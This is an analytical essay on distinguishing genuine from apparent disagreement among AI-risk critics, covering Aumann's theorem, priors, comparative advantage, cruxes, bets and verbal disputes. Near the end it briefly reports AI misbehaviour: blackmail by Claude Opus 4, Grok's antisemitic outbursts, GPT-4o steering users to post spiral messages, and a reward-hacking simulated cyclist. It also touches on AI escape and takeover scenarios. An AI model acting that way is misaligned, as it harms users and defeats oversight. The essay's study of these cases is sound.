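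"Nobody doing it" can be ambiguous as well. A researcher who joins one of these companies may argue that somebody else would have done the same work, so their own effect on the speed of AI is negligible. Ngo answers that the most likely replacement was often another alignment researcher, at a rival company, who was making the same excuse. Each of them could be right about their own contribution even if the group sped up AI considerably. Whether one person's work helps or harms is a separate question from whether the whole field's work does, and people who appear to disagree may be answering different questions.

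Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He is confident that alignment researchers were too ready to believe whatever justified their work, and that they should not be trusted with great power. Marks agrees that he should change what he does if work like his has made things worse. Ngo and Marks are therefore less directly opposed than Marks and Raemon, although Ngo wrote the post and Raemon only commented on it.

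The dispute extends to AI systems that do alignment research. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that the same weaknesses may hold back both safety research and ordinary AI research, including poor conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks with no answer key. Fixing those weaknesses for the sake of safety would then speed up other AI research too. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), automated research would be a net benefit if it advanced defences faster than dangers, but it could be a net harm if safety proves harder to speed up than capabilities, which the paper considers possible because safety is harder to measure.

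## Why people may choose different projects without contradicting each other

Raemon and Sam Marks expect different results from the same research, so at least one of them is mistaken. But two people can expect the same results from every project and still choose to work on different projects. They may want different things or have different skills, or one may have noticed that plenty of people are already working on the project the other chose.

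### Belief and attitude

In the 1940s, the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when one affirms something about the world and the other denies it. They disagree in attitude when one is for something and the other is against it, and at least one of them wants to change the other's attitude. For example, two friends who have agreed to dine together disagree in attitude if one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one, even if they agree on all the facts about both restaurants.

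Two friends who want to eat together have to agree on a place, but two donors can give to different projects. If each donor is content to leave the other alone, they don't disagree even in attitude.

Stevenson thought that attitudes often depend on beliefs, in which case evidence can settle a dispute that seems to be about values. A LessWrong thread from March 2012 provides an example. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the first post in a series on strategy, a user called XiXiDu argued that a slightly faulty Friendly AI might keep people alive in misery forever. XiXiDu suggested it might be better to build a machine that made the universe lifeless and free of suffering.

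Despite this stark difference in values, Wei Dai replied by listing ways the plan could fail by XiXiDu's own standard, rather than by defending the value of life. The machine might cause a great deal of suffering in a war with aliens or turn out to be capable of suffering itself, or somebody might steal its code and use it to make a sadistic AI. He argued that anyone who wanted to minimise suffering throughout the universe would have to solve many of the same problems as someone building Friendly AI. XiXiDu answered that making an AI that never simulated anyone was much easier than making a friendly one. By then they were arguing about which machine would be harder to build safely, so XiXiDu could have lost the argument and changed plans without changing values.

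People can also hold different beliefs and keep the same priorities. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), reported in the same thread that his colleagues were less worried about AI than he was. They had put probabilities of between 20% and 80% on a series of claims, such as that AI was possible this century and that an AI would rapidly improve itself. He recalled that these multiplied to between 10% and 20%. Modest differences on each claim can produce a large difference in the result, since three claims at 50% give 12.5% and three at 90% give about 73%.

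Another commenter inferred from the lower figures that FHI must be more concerned about something else, and asked what it was. Armstrong replied that his colleagues still considered AI one of the top risks, but disagreed with him and the Singularity Institute that it overwhelmed all the others. The commenter had mistaken a disagreement about the size of the AI risk for one about how it ranked against other risks.

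### What one more researcher would add

A donor or researcher choosing a project needs to know its marginal value, which is the benefit of one more unit of effort, given what people are already doing. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, often estimate marginal value by multiplying three factors. Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar would increase the effort, so it is high when few people are working on the problem.

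Suppose two researchers agree on the following figures, in which a point is one percentage point on the chance of a good outcome.

| | Friendly AI | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 20 points | 10 points |
| Share solved by 1% more effort | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| People already at work | 4 | 200 |
| Extra effort from one more person | 25% | 0.5% |
| Value of one more person | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |

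Security is twenty times as tractable as Friendly AI, but one more person does five times as much good in Friendly AI because so few people work on it. If the Friendly AI team grew to 40, another recruit would increase the effort by only 2.5% and add 0.005 points, half of what the same person would add in security. One researcher could therefore recommend Friendly AI before the team grew and another could recommend security afterwards without contradicting each other. If they made these recommendations at the same time, they might resolve the difference just by checking how many people the institute had hired.

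*AI Risk and Opportunity* includes the question of how valuable strategy is compared with direct work on the problem. Armstrong answered that the field needed both, and possibly more strategy at the time. Someone who heard only "more strategy" might think he had a low opinion of direct work.

The order of the work matters too. A commenter on *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* thought that Dai's seven suggestions were mostly things to do in sequence, since people would have to understand the risks, for instance, before they could recommend good laws. On that view, someone who researches the risks now can agree with someone who thinks better laws will matter most in the end.

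### Best for me and best for the field

Researchers also differ in their skills. Suppose a mathematician and an engineer both accept this table of how much good each would do in each kind of work.

| | Theory | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 10 | 3 |
| Engineer | 1 | 6 |

The mathematician should work on theory and the engineer on security, for a total of 16, compared with 11 if both worked on theory and 9 if both worked on security. The mathematician is right to say "I should work on theory", and the engineer is right to say "I should work on security". But if they write "theory is the best project" and "security is the best project" on a forum, they will appear to contradict each other.

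The best choice is sometimes to leave the work one does best to somebody else. Suppose a programmer who would add 5 in theory and 7 in security joins the engineer, and each field has one vacancy. If the programmer takes the security job, the engineer has to do theory, and the total is 8 (7 + 1). If they swap, it is 11 (5 + 6). The programmer adds only 2 less in theory than in security, while the engineer would add 5 less. Economists call this comparative advantage. We can therefore infer very little from the programmer's choice of theory about which project the programmer thinks is more valuable in general, or even which one the programmer does better.

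How the field should spend its money is a separate question from what each person should work on. A donor who can pay one salary does the most good by hiring the mathematician for theory. If the mathematician already has a salary and the engineer doesn't, the next salary should go to the engineer. The mathematician can therefore work full-time on theory and sincerely tell donors to fund security. Muehlhauser said that a Friendly AI team would need recruits who barely existed yet, and a donor who can't find anyone to hire for theory can't fund it, even if it would be worth 10.

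But if the mathematician and the engineer both advise the same donor on which salary to fund next, they are answering the same question. If their answers differ, they disagree about something, such as who is available or what the donor should value.

### "Why do you say this is a disagreement?"

Armstrong had a difference of this kind with the Singularity Institute. He had recommended pushing for uploading and making a "solid push" to find out whether oracle AIs could work. When Dai asked about his most important disagreements with people at the institute, Armstrong replied that he thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be "implementable on time", so he wanted to explore other routes.

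Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong regular, asked, "Why do you say this is a disagreement?" He wanted to know who at the institute thought Friendly AI was likely to be ready in time. Nesov didn't, but he considered Friendly AI research as valuable as the alternatives because he thought they were also unlikely to succeed.

Armstrong and Nesov therefore agreed on the claim that Armstrong had called his main disagreement. Armstrong then restated his disagreement. He expected less gain from pursuing Friendly AI than from pursuing other methods, which were "less likely to work, but more likely to be implementable", and he thought the institute would reject this assessment. Nesov did not accept this comparison between projects and asked how the other methods could have a higher expected value if they were less likely to work.

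Part of the trouble was that Armstrong and Nesov used the word "work" differently. Armstrong explained that he was separating the chance of completing a project from the chance that the completed machine would be safe. If Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, ever agreed on a design for a Friendly AI, he would expect it to work, but he doubted that they would get that far. He thought they were more likely to agree on an oracle design, but that an oracle was less likely to be safe. Nesov was using "work" for the whole process, from starting the project to getting a good result.

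Suppose, using invented numbers, that Friendly AI has a 2% chance of being ready in time and a 90% chance of being safe if it is, while an oracle has a 30% chance of being ready in time and a 20% chance of being safe if it is. The chance of getting a safe machine in time is then 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, for Friendly AI and 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, for the oracle. The oracle is therefore less likely to work in Armstrong's sense (being safe if it is ready) but more likely to work in Nesov's (being both ready and safe).

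On these numbers, the oracle project also has a 24% chance of producing an unsafe oracle. If a safe machine adds 100 units of value compared with nobody trying, and an unsafe oracle subtracts 10, the oracle project is worth 6 − 2.4, or 3.6 units, and Friendly AI about 1.8. If an unsafe oracle subtracts 20, the oracle project is worth 1.2 units and Friendly AI is worth more. Two people could therefore agree on all four probabilities and still rank the projects in opposite orders, because they differ on how bad an unsafe oracle would be.

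Dai had a similar worry. He told Armstrong that an oracle seemed a short step from an unfriendly AI but a long way from a friendly one, since somebody would still have to solve ethics. Armstrong replied that he wasn't advocating building an oracle, and only wanted people who were going to build a general AI anyway to make it an oracle. He hoped for a period in which people could see that superintelligence was possible and experiment with it while they were still alive. Dai asked how long that period would last, which mattered because a long enough one would have answered much of his objection.

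Armstrong and Nesov also disagreed about uploading. Armstrong recommended pushing for it now. Nesov considered fast uploads the most plausible alternative to Friendly AI, but he opposed pushing for uploading now because he concluded that it should come late, once there was enough hardware to run the uploaded minds quickly.

None of this made much difference to what Armstrong worked on. He said he had not bothered to resolve his disagreement with the institute because, even if its staff were right, it was valuable for the group to have someone looking into other routes. He could therefore have conceded every point to Nesov and kept studying oracles. Muehlhauser wrote in the same thread that he was "not wedded to doing FAI" and was ultimately concerned with doing whatever was best.

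### Aumann's theorem

Five months later, Dai inferred that most of the critics were being less than rational. His inference relied on the premise that "ideal reasoners are not supposed to disagree".

His premise goes back to a theorem about probabilities. A person's prior is the probability they give to something before seeing the evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. The posteriors are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

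Two people can come to agree without sharing their evidence. Suppose both start with a 50% prior that uploading will be possible by some date. Each privately reads one report, and the reports are independent, each with an 80% chance of being right. One report predicts that uploading will be possible, so its reader moves to 80%. The other predicts that it won't, so its reader moves to 20%. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other's report predicted. The two reports cancel out, so both people return to 50%.

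If they had started with priors of 90% and 10%, the two reports would still have cancelled out, leaving them at 90% and 10%. They could keep disagreeing forever without either of them making an arithmetic mistake.

The critics of 2012 did not meet the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem. Dai's list contains projects but no probabilities, so there were no posteriors to become common knowledge. Nobody showed that the critics had the same priors. The proof also requires each person to know that the other updates correctly, and Dai did not believe that the critics did. Seven perfectly rational people could have produced this list if they had never compared their estimates.

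Dai might answer that these people had been arguing in public for years, and that ideal reasoners would have used the time to compare estimates. That is a fair reply for critics who disagree about facts, but Aumann's theorem covers only what people believe, not what they want. One commenter on *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* pointed out that if "I value paper clips and you value thumbtacks", we can both be entirely rational and still disagree about what to do. Even two people with the same values and beliefs could rightly take different jobs, like the mathematician and the engineer.

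Another commenter found Dai's inference condescending, because the suggestions were not all mutually exclusive and people with different values could prefer different ones. The commenter also said that people can agree only if all their evidence is shareable and their priors are close enough. The first requirement is too strong, since the two readers above agreed without sharing their reports. The point about priors is better. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's essays contained too little evidence about superhuman AI on reasonable hardware to overcome a difference in priors. If so, a careful reader could finish them still unconvinced.

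Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, rejected the premise that ideal thinkers would agree. "My ideal thinkers do disagree, even with themselves", he wrote, especially about areas as radically uncertain as this one. He didn't give an argument there. But if the evidence is too thin to favour any one prior, a sensible person might find several reasonable and so have no single probability for others to agree with. Aumann's model doesn't cover such a person, because it assumes everyone has a definite prior.

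### Where priors come from

The best defence of Dai's premise is the argument that different priors alone don't justify disagreement. The economists Cowen and Hanson thank both Dai and Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements of *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), so Dai had probably known this argument for years. In their summary of Aumann's result, quoted by Econlib (2015), they concede that he needed many strong assumptions, but still regard it as a robust finding that honest people who seek the truth and have common priors should not knowingly disagree.

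People often knowingly disagree. Cowen and Hanson think that random influences on belief could explain this, together with priors that favour each person's own reasoning over other people's. But people seem to disapprove of such priors when they criticise others. Because people don't apply the same standard to themselves, the two economists conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest.

Real people can't do all the calculations an ideal reasoner would. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considered two people who want to reason ideally from a common prior but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about something only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error that doesn't depend on the state of the world. Two such critics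 who differed over uploading would therefore also disagree about how prone one of them was to error, and it would be odd to explain that second disagreement by saying that one of them knew more about brains.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson examines how people come to have different priors. He gives each person a "pre-prior", which includes their beliefs about how they and others acquired their priors. A consistent person's prior should be what they would get by starting from their pre-prior and learning which priors everyone received.

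Suppose you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister didn't. You give uploading an 80% chance of success and she gives it 20%. You both accept that you got your genes by a fair lottery that had nothing to do with brain scanning. If the lottery had gone the other way, you would say 20%. If your pre-prior for uploading was 50%, learning that you have the gene shouldn't change it. You could justify 80% only if you thought people were four times as likely to get the gene in worlds where uploading will succeed, which nobody believes about a gene for optimism.

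Hanson concluded that ideal reasoners who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. To keep a different prior, you need some reason to think that whatever produced yours was more likely to produce accurate beliefs. Some of the critics may have had such a reason. A neuroscientist, for example, could say that her view of uploading came from years of studying brains, while Dai's came from reading about it on the internet. She and Dai would then disagree about the origins of their beliefs, which Hanson's argument allows.

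The argument remains controversial. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later review, calls it "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration. Yudkowsky thinks justification has to stop somewhere, so nobody has to give up a prior just because a biased process produced it. Twelve years after the paper came out, Hanson was still defending common priors in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. But when he returned to the wider question of disagreement in *On Disagreement, Again*, he reported a "mixed intermediate" position, which he called unusual for him.

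Even if Hanson's argument is right, it doesn't fully support Dai's conclusion. It applies to two critics who know that they give different probabilities to the same event and can't say why either should be the better judge. Most of the critics on Dai's list had only named projects, so anyone who wanted to show that they were irrational would first have to find out whether they disagreed about a probability at all.

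### Optimism about the unfamiliar

Armstrong had already applied something like Hanson's advice to himself. He suspected that he was more worried about AI than his FHI colleagues because AI risk had drawn him to the institute, while they had come through other subjects. He also spent much more time on LessWrong, where people talked about AI constantly. Neither fact has anything to do with how dangerous AI is. He told Dai that his "considered opinion" was that AI was less risky than he individually believed.

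Dai suspected that he favoured uploading because he had barely studied it. This suspicion had the same form, since unfamiliarity is also a poor reason to expect a technology to succeed. He needed Aumann's theorem, or something like it, to draw his inference about the other critics, but only his own track record to doubt himself.

A bias like this can put projects in the wrong order even when some of the estimates are correct. Suppose Dai overrates every new technology by 4 units, and each month of study removes one unit of the error. He has studied Friendly AI for four months and correctly values it at 5. Uploading is worth 3, but he has only just heard of it, so he values it at 7 and recommends it. If he knows about the habit, he should mark uploading down, but he won't know by how much until he has studied it enough to no longer need the correction.

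Dai did not diagnose the other critics because he did not want to offend them, though he thought readers could easily think of explanations themselves. His own explanation fits at least one of them, Szabo, badly. Szabo had spent years on computer security and law, the two subjects he recommended. He might have had the opposite bias and overrated what was familiar. But he could also contribute the most in those fields, so he may just have been recommending the work he was best placed to judge.

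## How to ask for an example of real disagreement

private_messaging had demanded an example such as a promoter of intelligence amplification who thought that computer security made a catastrophe more likely.

That would be a disagreement about sign, but people can also disagree about size or order, so the demand was too strict as a general test of disagreement. Suppose one critic thinks a decade of security research would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and another thinks it would cut it by 0.01 points. Neither would call the research harmful, but at least one of them is badly wrong, and a donor would want to know which.

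It was about right for one of Dai's claims, though. In his post, he observed only that few critics agreed on what to do instead, and disagreements about order or size would be enough to show that. But in his follow-up comment, he also doubted that the critics could safely pool their money, and to support that he needed at least one critic who thought another's project did serious harm.

### Dai's examples

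Dai gave four examples in the thread under *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, and added to them when private_messaging objected.

He began with Karnofsky, who "presumably" thought that many academic approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI) were too risky because they were designs for agents. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, though definitions vary widely. In Karnofsky's sense, an agent works out the best action and carries it out, while a tool works it out but only displays it, as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. Karnofsky believed that tools were safer than agents, even agents that used the best theory of Friendliness anyone could reasonably hope for. He thought the institute was increasing the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

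Karnofsky's post gives less support to Dai's guess about the academics. He thought people should expect AGI to work as a tool by default, since practically all existing software could run as one. Someone who expects that could be fairly relaxed about what academic researchers are building. Karnofsky clearly disagreed with the institute about whether its emphasis on agents was helping, but Dai needed critics who disagreed with one another.

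Dai had a better example in uploading. He said that Nick Szabo thought working on it was a waste of time, while David Dalrymple, who had also criticised Friendly AI, was working on it directly. In reply, private_messaging said that nobody could work on uploading yet, and that people were instead working on neurology, which helps to treat brain disorders and might or might not lead to uploading one day. On this view, someone could agree with Szabo that uploading was a hopeless goal and still be glad that Dalrymple was doing his research.

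That does more to reconcile the two projects than the two men's views. If Dalrymple chose the work because he expected it to lead to uploading, he and Szabo disagreed about its chances, regardless of whether it helped patients. But a person's job is only indirect evidence of what they believe, and Dai summarized Szabo's opinion in a single line. Even if Dai's summary is accurate, Szabo considered the research wasted effort, which is very different from considering it dangerous.

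Dai came closest to meeting the demand when he used himself as an example. He had promoted intelligence amplification and argued that security work was of little use, while Szabo had recommended it. private_messaging then agreed with Dai that security work was of little use, but for a different reason, which was that they did not believe in a "foom", the forum's word for an AI that suddenly improves itself and spreads over the internet. If a foom were possible, private_messaging thought security research could stop it by producing the means to write provably unhackable software. Dai replied that he disagreed with both private_messaging and Szabo about whether such software was feasible.

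The clearest contradiction in the thread is over whether provably unhackable software is feasible. The two people who disagree about this gave the same verdict on security research, so anyone who compared only their recommendations would have missed the disagreement.

Dai reported that Robin Hanson, the last of the four, expected the Singularity to be important and thought people could improve it with better laws and institutions, or by developing some technologies before others. Hanson would presumably reject the advice to stop worrying and work on mundane goals, but Dai did not name anyone who had given it, so there was no second party to the disagreement. Dai could have found the same combination of views at GiveWell, which in 2010 advised against donating to the institute and, in the same post, called the risks of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off any discussion of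 them.

private_messaging also complained about the choice of critics. Someone who did not take the subject seriously would never have written a detailed critique, so a list of well-known critics would leave out most of the people who really thought everyone should drop it. This helps Dai more than private_messaging. If the missing critics had been included, there would probably have been more disagreement.

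### Arguing from premises you reject

When Dai asked whether he had now met the request, private_messaging answered that the critics' arguments were "highly conditional" on speculations they had adopted for the sake of argument. One critic might tell the institute, "If you're right that an AI could escape over the internet, you should be working on security." Another might say that security research is of little use. These views are compatible, and private_messaging had held both in a single comment, accepting the "if" sentence but denying that an AI would escape.

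It helps to ask whether the critic believes the premise before treating a recommendation as evidence of disagreement. Szabo's advice to work on security would contradict private_messaging's low opinion of it only if Szabo based the advice on his own assumptions. Given his career, he probably did, but this isn't clear from Dai's summary.

private_messaging's other answer was that most critics would consider even the alternatives they found far-fetched "much more realizable than FAI". This may well be true. Karnofsky, for one, thought that a tool-AGI was possible and could make any earlier work on Friendliness theory irrelevant. But it is a different claim from the one private_messaging started with. The critics could all agree that Friendly AI was the least feasible project on the list and still contradict one another about the rest of it, as Dai and private_messaging did about software.

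So Dai had found at least one real disagreement about feasibility, and probably one about whether uploading research was worth anything. He had not found two critics who disagreed about whether a project did harm, so he still had no example to support his doubts about a shared fund.

### Could one person believe both?

The two could have shortened much of this argument by first agreeing on how to recognise an example. The joint-acceptance test, which researchers have since automated, is the easiest to start with. Someone using it writes out each view in full, including the standard, the date and the comparison its author has in mind, then checks whether one person could consistently hold both.

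Writing the views out in full usually shows whether people really disagree. The mathematician and the engineer, for example, only seemed to contradict each other because they had left out the words "for me".

The test applies to statements, so it can miss a disagreement between the people who made them. "Security is better than Friendly AI" and "uploading is better than Friendly AI" pass the test even if the critics who made them strongly disagree about security and uploading. The only way to find such a disagreement is to ask each critic about the other's project.

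Checking the statements in pairs can also miss a contradiction. If three critics' claims form a circle, like the majority votes on security, uploading and intelligence amplification, one person could accept any two of the claims but not all three.

The test is too sensitive for probabilities. One person can't give uploading both a 60% and a 61% chance of success, just as they can't give it both 1% and 99%. Two critics who differ by one percentage point do disagree, but the difference is too small to be worth arguing about.

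### Would you want it stopped?

To find out whether a critic thinks a project does harm, you can ask whether they would want it closed even if its money would then vanish and its staff would do nothing. billswift, who was glad that someone was trying to build a Friendly AI, would not want the project closed.

MIRI now gives the opposite answer about a much larger project. MIRI (2024) described its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. It believes that nothing less will prevent future AI systems from destroying humanity. MIRI would object to this development even if the companies' investors had no better use for their money, so it disagrees about sign with anyone who thinks the development is doing good.

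Karnofsky's position in 2012 was harder to classify. He thought withholding money from the institute was probably better for its own mission than donating, given how much it already had. But he would not take this "to the furthest extreme", because he found the case for giving the institute some funding stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. Suppose an organisation's first $200,000 does 5 units of good and its next $300,000 does 2 units of harm. A critic who believed this would want the organisation to exist, because it does 3 units of good overall, but would still advise everyone to stop donating. Anyone using the test should therefore ask separately whether the project does good overall and whether giving it more money would do good.

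Karnofsky also hoped that, if the institute would not change, it would lose support, freeing resources for other approaches. That reason would no longer apply if the money couldn't go anywhere else, but his worry that the institute was steering people towards dangerous agents would remain.

A critic can think a project is harmful and still not want anyone to stop it, perhaps because banning research would set a bad precedent or because a less careful group would take over. Others, like Xachariah with uploading, may only want the project delayed. If two critics are both happy for every project to continue, their answers don't show which project each thinks is best.

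### Looking for the claim that matters

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2017), listed on LessWrong's *Falsifiability* page, describes a method in which two people who disagree each look for their own cruxes, then compare them to find a claim they disagree about that is a crux for both. They can then argue about that claim, which is usually narrower and easier to investigate than the original dispute.

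Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, came close to doing this before the method had a name. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He said that if Karnofsky disagreed, they should spend a day going over the evidence behind their estimates to see whether they could bring the estimates closer together.

They made more progress by email. Karnofsky described a program that would predict the result of any proposed action and simply print its prediction. Tallinn replied that the program might be too weak to improve itself, might be strong enough and do so, or might be strong enough but for some reason not do so. They agreed that a powerful predictor that didn't improve itself would still be dangerous, since somebody could use it to take over the world. They also agreed that research on Friendliness would probably not help much once such a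 program existed.

Tallinn and Karnofsky still disagreed about whether the self-improving program or the predictor would be easier to build. Tallinn thought the self-improving program would be easier, because developers could use its early versions to create the later ones. Karnofsky thought that developers would first have to tell the program what counted as an improvement in general intelligence, and that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to do that could write the predictor directly.

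Karnofsky added that people had mostly written superhuman chess programs themselves, instead of giving a program the rules and letting it learn. In 2017, however, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. This weakens his argument but doesn't settle the question, because he had also argued that chess was a special case, since programmers can simulate a chessboard perfectly and can't simulate the world.

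This may have been a crux for Karnofsky, who thought the institute's work would matter only if AI arrived in the way the institute expected. It was less clearly a crux for Tallinn. He thought the research could still prevent the dangerous predictor by making it more likely that somebody built a Friendly AI first, so he could have lost the argument about self-improvement and kept donating.

Some people have no single crux. Suppose a donor will support AI safety work as long as the risk of catastrophe is above 15%, and sees three independent ways it could happen, each with a 10% chance. The total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a critic refutes one of the three, the risk falls to 19% and the donor keeps supporting the work. The critic may conclude that nothing would change the donor's mind, although refuting a second would lower the risk to 10% and end the donor's support.

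### Putting money on it

A bet is supposed to make people say what they really expect. Two people tried to arrange one in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). The person who had reposted the essay was willing to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of transformative AI. A commenter answered that no odds could make an ordinary bet on this worthwhile, because once the "crazy AI stuff" had happened, everybody would be either dead or living in abundance, and the winnings would be worthless.

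The believer in early AI would therefore have to receive the money first. The two discussed terms under which the sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately, and the believer would pay back $2,000, increased in line with the growth of global shares, if nothing drastic had happened by the end of 2034.

The sceptic also guessed there was a 25% chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to AI. Let *p* be the chance that AI makes money worthless by the end of 2034. Compared with holding shares, the sceptic expects to get back 2 × 0.75 × (1 − *p*) times the stake, which is more than the stake if *p* is below a third. A believer who intends to pay expects to give back 2 × (1 − *p*) times the stake, and comes out ahead only if *p* is above a half.

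If both signed, we would learn that one gave a probability below a third and the other above a half. But the terms depend so heavily on trust that the bet can't distinguish someone who thinks the chance is one in a million from someone who thinks it is 30%, since both would be happy to take the sceptic's side. The commenter also said that the date of transformative AI was not a crux, because the argument was about whether the essay's reasoning was sound. Then the commenter got busy and put off deciding for a month or two.

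Published forecasts avoid some of these problems, because two people can compare probabilities for dozens of events without having to trust each other to pay. But their forecasts still have to differ on events that will be settled while there is time to learn from the result.

### Barring the word

These methods won't help much if the two parties are using the same word for different things. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed barring the word that seems to be causing trouble and having the parties try to restate their dispute without it. If they can find a sentence without the word that they still disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, the dispute was not merely verbal. If they can't find one, it probably was.

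Armstrong and Nesov had a similar problem with the word "work". Part of their dispute disappeared once Armstrong explained that he meant "be safe if somebody completes it". Their remaining disagreement, about whether other methods had a higher expected value than Friendly AI, was real.

"AGI" causes the same trouble on a larger scale. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* begins with six statements that Muehlhauser had already agreed on with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, including the claims that AGI is likely this century and that it could be an existential risk. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, had said he agreed too, depending on what "AGI" meant, so Muehlhauser first asked him what he meant by it.

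An invented example shows how much the answer can matter. Suppose the users of a forecasting website predict "weak AGI" in 2028 and "strong AGI" in 2032, while a panel of experts predicts "AGI" in 2050. A group of amateurs with a good forecasting record answers the panel's question with 2047.

If we avoid the word "AGI", these may turn out to be forecasts of three different things. Suppose the website's weaker question is about a single system that can do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Its stronger question also requires good results across many academic subjects and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. The panel's question is about AI that is better than nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

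Someone who says "AGI by 2028" and someone who says "AGI by 2050" may therefore agree about what machines will be able to do and when. Both could expect a machine to pass the exam and play the game by 2028, but not to outdo nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers until 2050. To find out whether they disagree, each would have to give a date for the other's definition.

In the example, the answers fill only some of the boxes.

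| | "Weak AGI" | "Strong AGI" | The panel's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website users | 2028 | 2032 | |
| Experts | | | 2050 |
| Amateurs | | | 2047 |

In the first row, the people stay the same, and changing the definition moves the date by four years. In the last column, different people use the same definition, and their dates differ by three years.

That leaves the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050, where both the definition and the people differ. If the experts had answered the website's stronger question and said 2035, we could attribute 15 of those years to the definition and three to the people. If they had said 2047, the split would be reversed. The numbers in the table are compatible with either.

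The definitions can't be neatly ranked from easy to hard. An AI that outperformed almost every professional at desk work but couldn't assemble a model car would meet the panel's definition and fail the website's stronger one.

The form of the question matters too. Suppose the panel had asked for the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, assuming that it arrived before 2100. An expert who answered 2050, but saw only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The date by which that expert thought AGI more likely than not would be later than 2050.

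Chalmers's test also has limits. With terms as basic as "good", two people may run out of other words before they find out whether they disagree. And sometimes the choice of word matters in itself. If a contract gives a company new rights once it has built AGI, the parties can agree on exactly what a system does and still dispute whether it counts as AGI.

### Asking the worried side for a test

In 2012, someone who claimed that AI's critics disagreed had to produce examples. In 2025, Barnett and the other founders of the AI company Mechanize asked people who worry about AI to produce testable claims. The founders reported that their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. They complained that this argument had no standard version to answer, so they chose the nearest thing to one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

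Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers keep using anything like today's training methods, AI will end up with preferences very different from ours. They say that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues asked what this theory predicts about weaker systems that people can study now. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof from a real superintelligence, but they consider the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about the weaker systems.

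The book's online appendix does offer some evidence. It lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this was distinctly human. Hitler was a real person, so an AI that imitates him is hardly showing alien drives.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answered that essay almost line by line and pointed to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. That does seem fairly alien. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the whole issue was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. The commenter has a point by the joint-acceptance test, since one person could believe both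 that every failure on the list was human and that a superintelligence with the same failings would be a disaster.

Barnett and colleagues thought the theory would most naturally predict that AI would plot to kill everyone. The essay's best argument, written in November 2025, was that the millions of people who use AI every day "rarely, if ever" caught it doing this. S.K. disagreed about what the theory predicts, arguing that a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying, since no existing model could succeed or survive without people.

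How much the friendly behaviour of today's AI systems tells us depends on how strongly each side expected it. Suppose the worried theory gives a 95% chance that today's weak systems will seem friendly, because their developers train them to, and the optimistic theory gives 99%. Seeing friendly systems then favours optimism by a factor of only 99/95, or about 1.04. If the worried theory gave friendliness only a 50% chance, the factor would be about 2. S.K. reads the worried theory as strongly predicting friendly systems, while Barnett and colleagues read it as predicting them less strongly. On S.K.'s reading, friendly chatbots barely count against the theory, but they can't support it either.

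Successful predictions need the same care. Another commenter on the forum objected to giving Yudkowsky credit for predicting how modern AI would misbehave, because researchers had known about such behaviour for years before he wrote about Friendly AI. In a 1998 experiment, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If everyone in the field already expects AI to exploit badly designed rewards, another example can't show that Yudkowsky's theory is better than theirs.

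A theory can also correctly predict where something will end up without predicting much about the route. If you drop a marble into a bowl, you can be sure it will come to rest at the bottom, though you couldn't draw its path. But you could still predict that it will lose height on the way, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for roughly that kind of prediction. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees that the theory needs one. Because the field is so young, it treats the lack of an agreed argument as only weak evidence against the danger, but it is wary of assigning high probabilities to doom. So someone could accept Barnett and colleagues' main complaint and still take the risk seriously.

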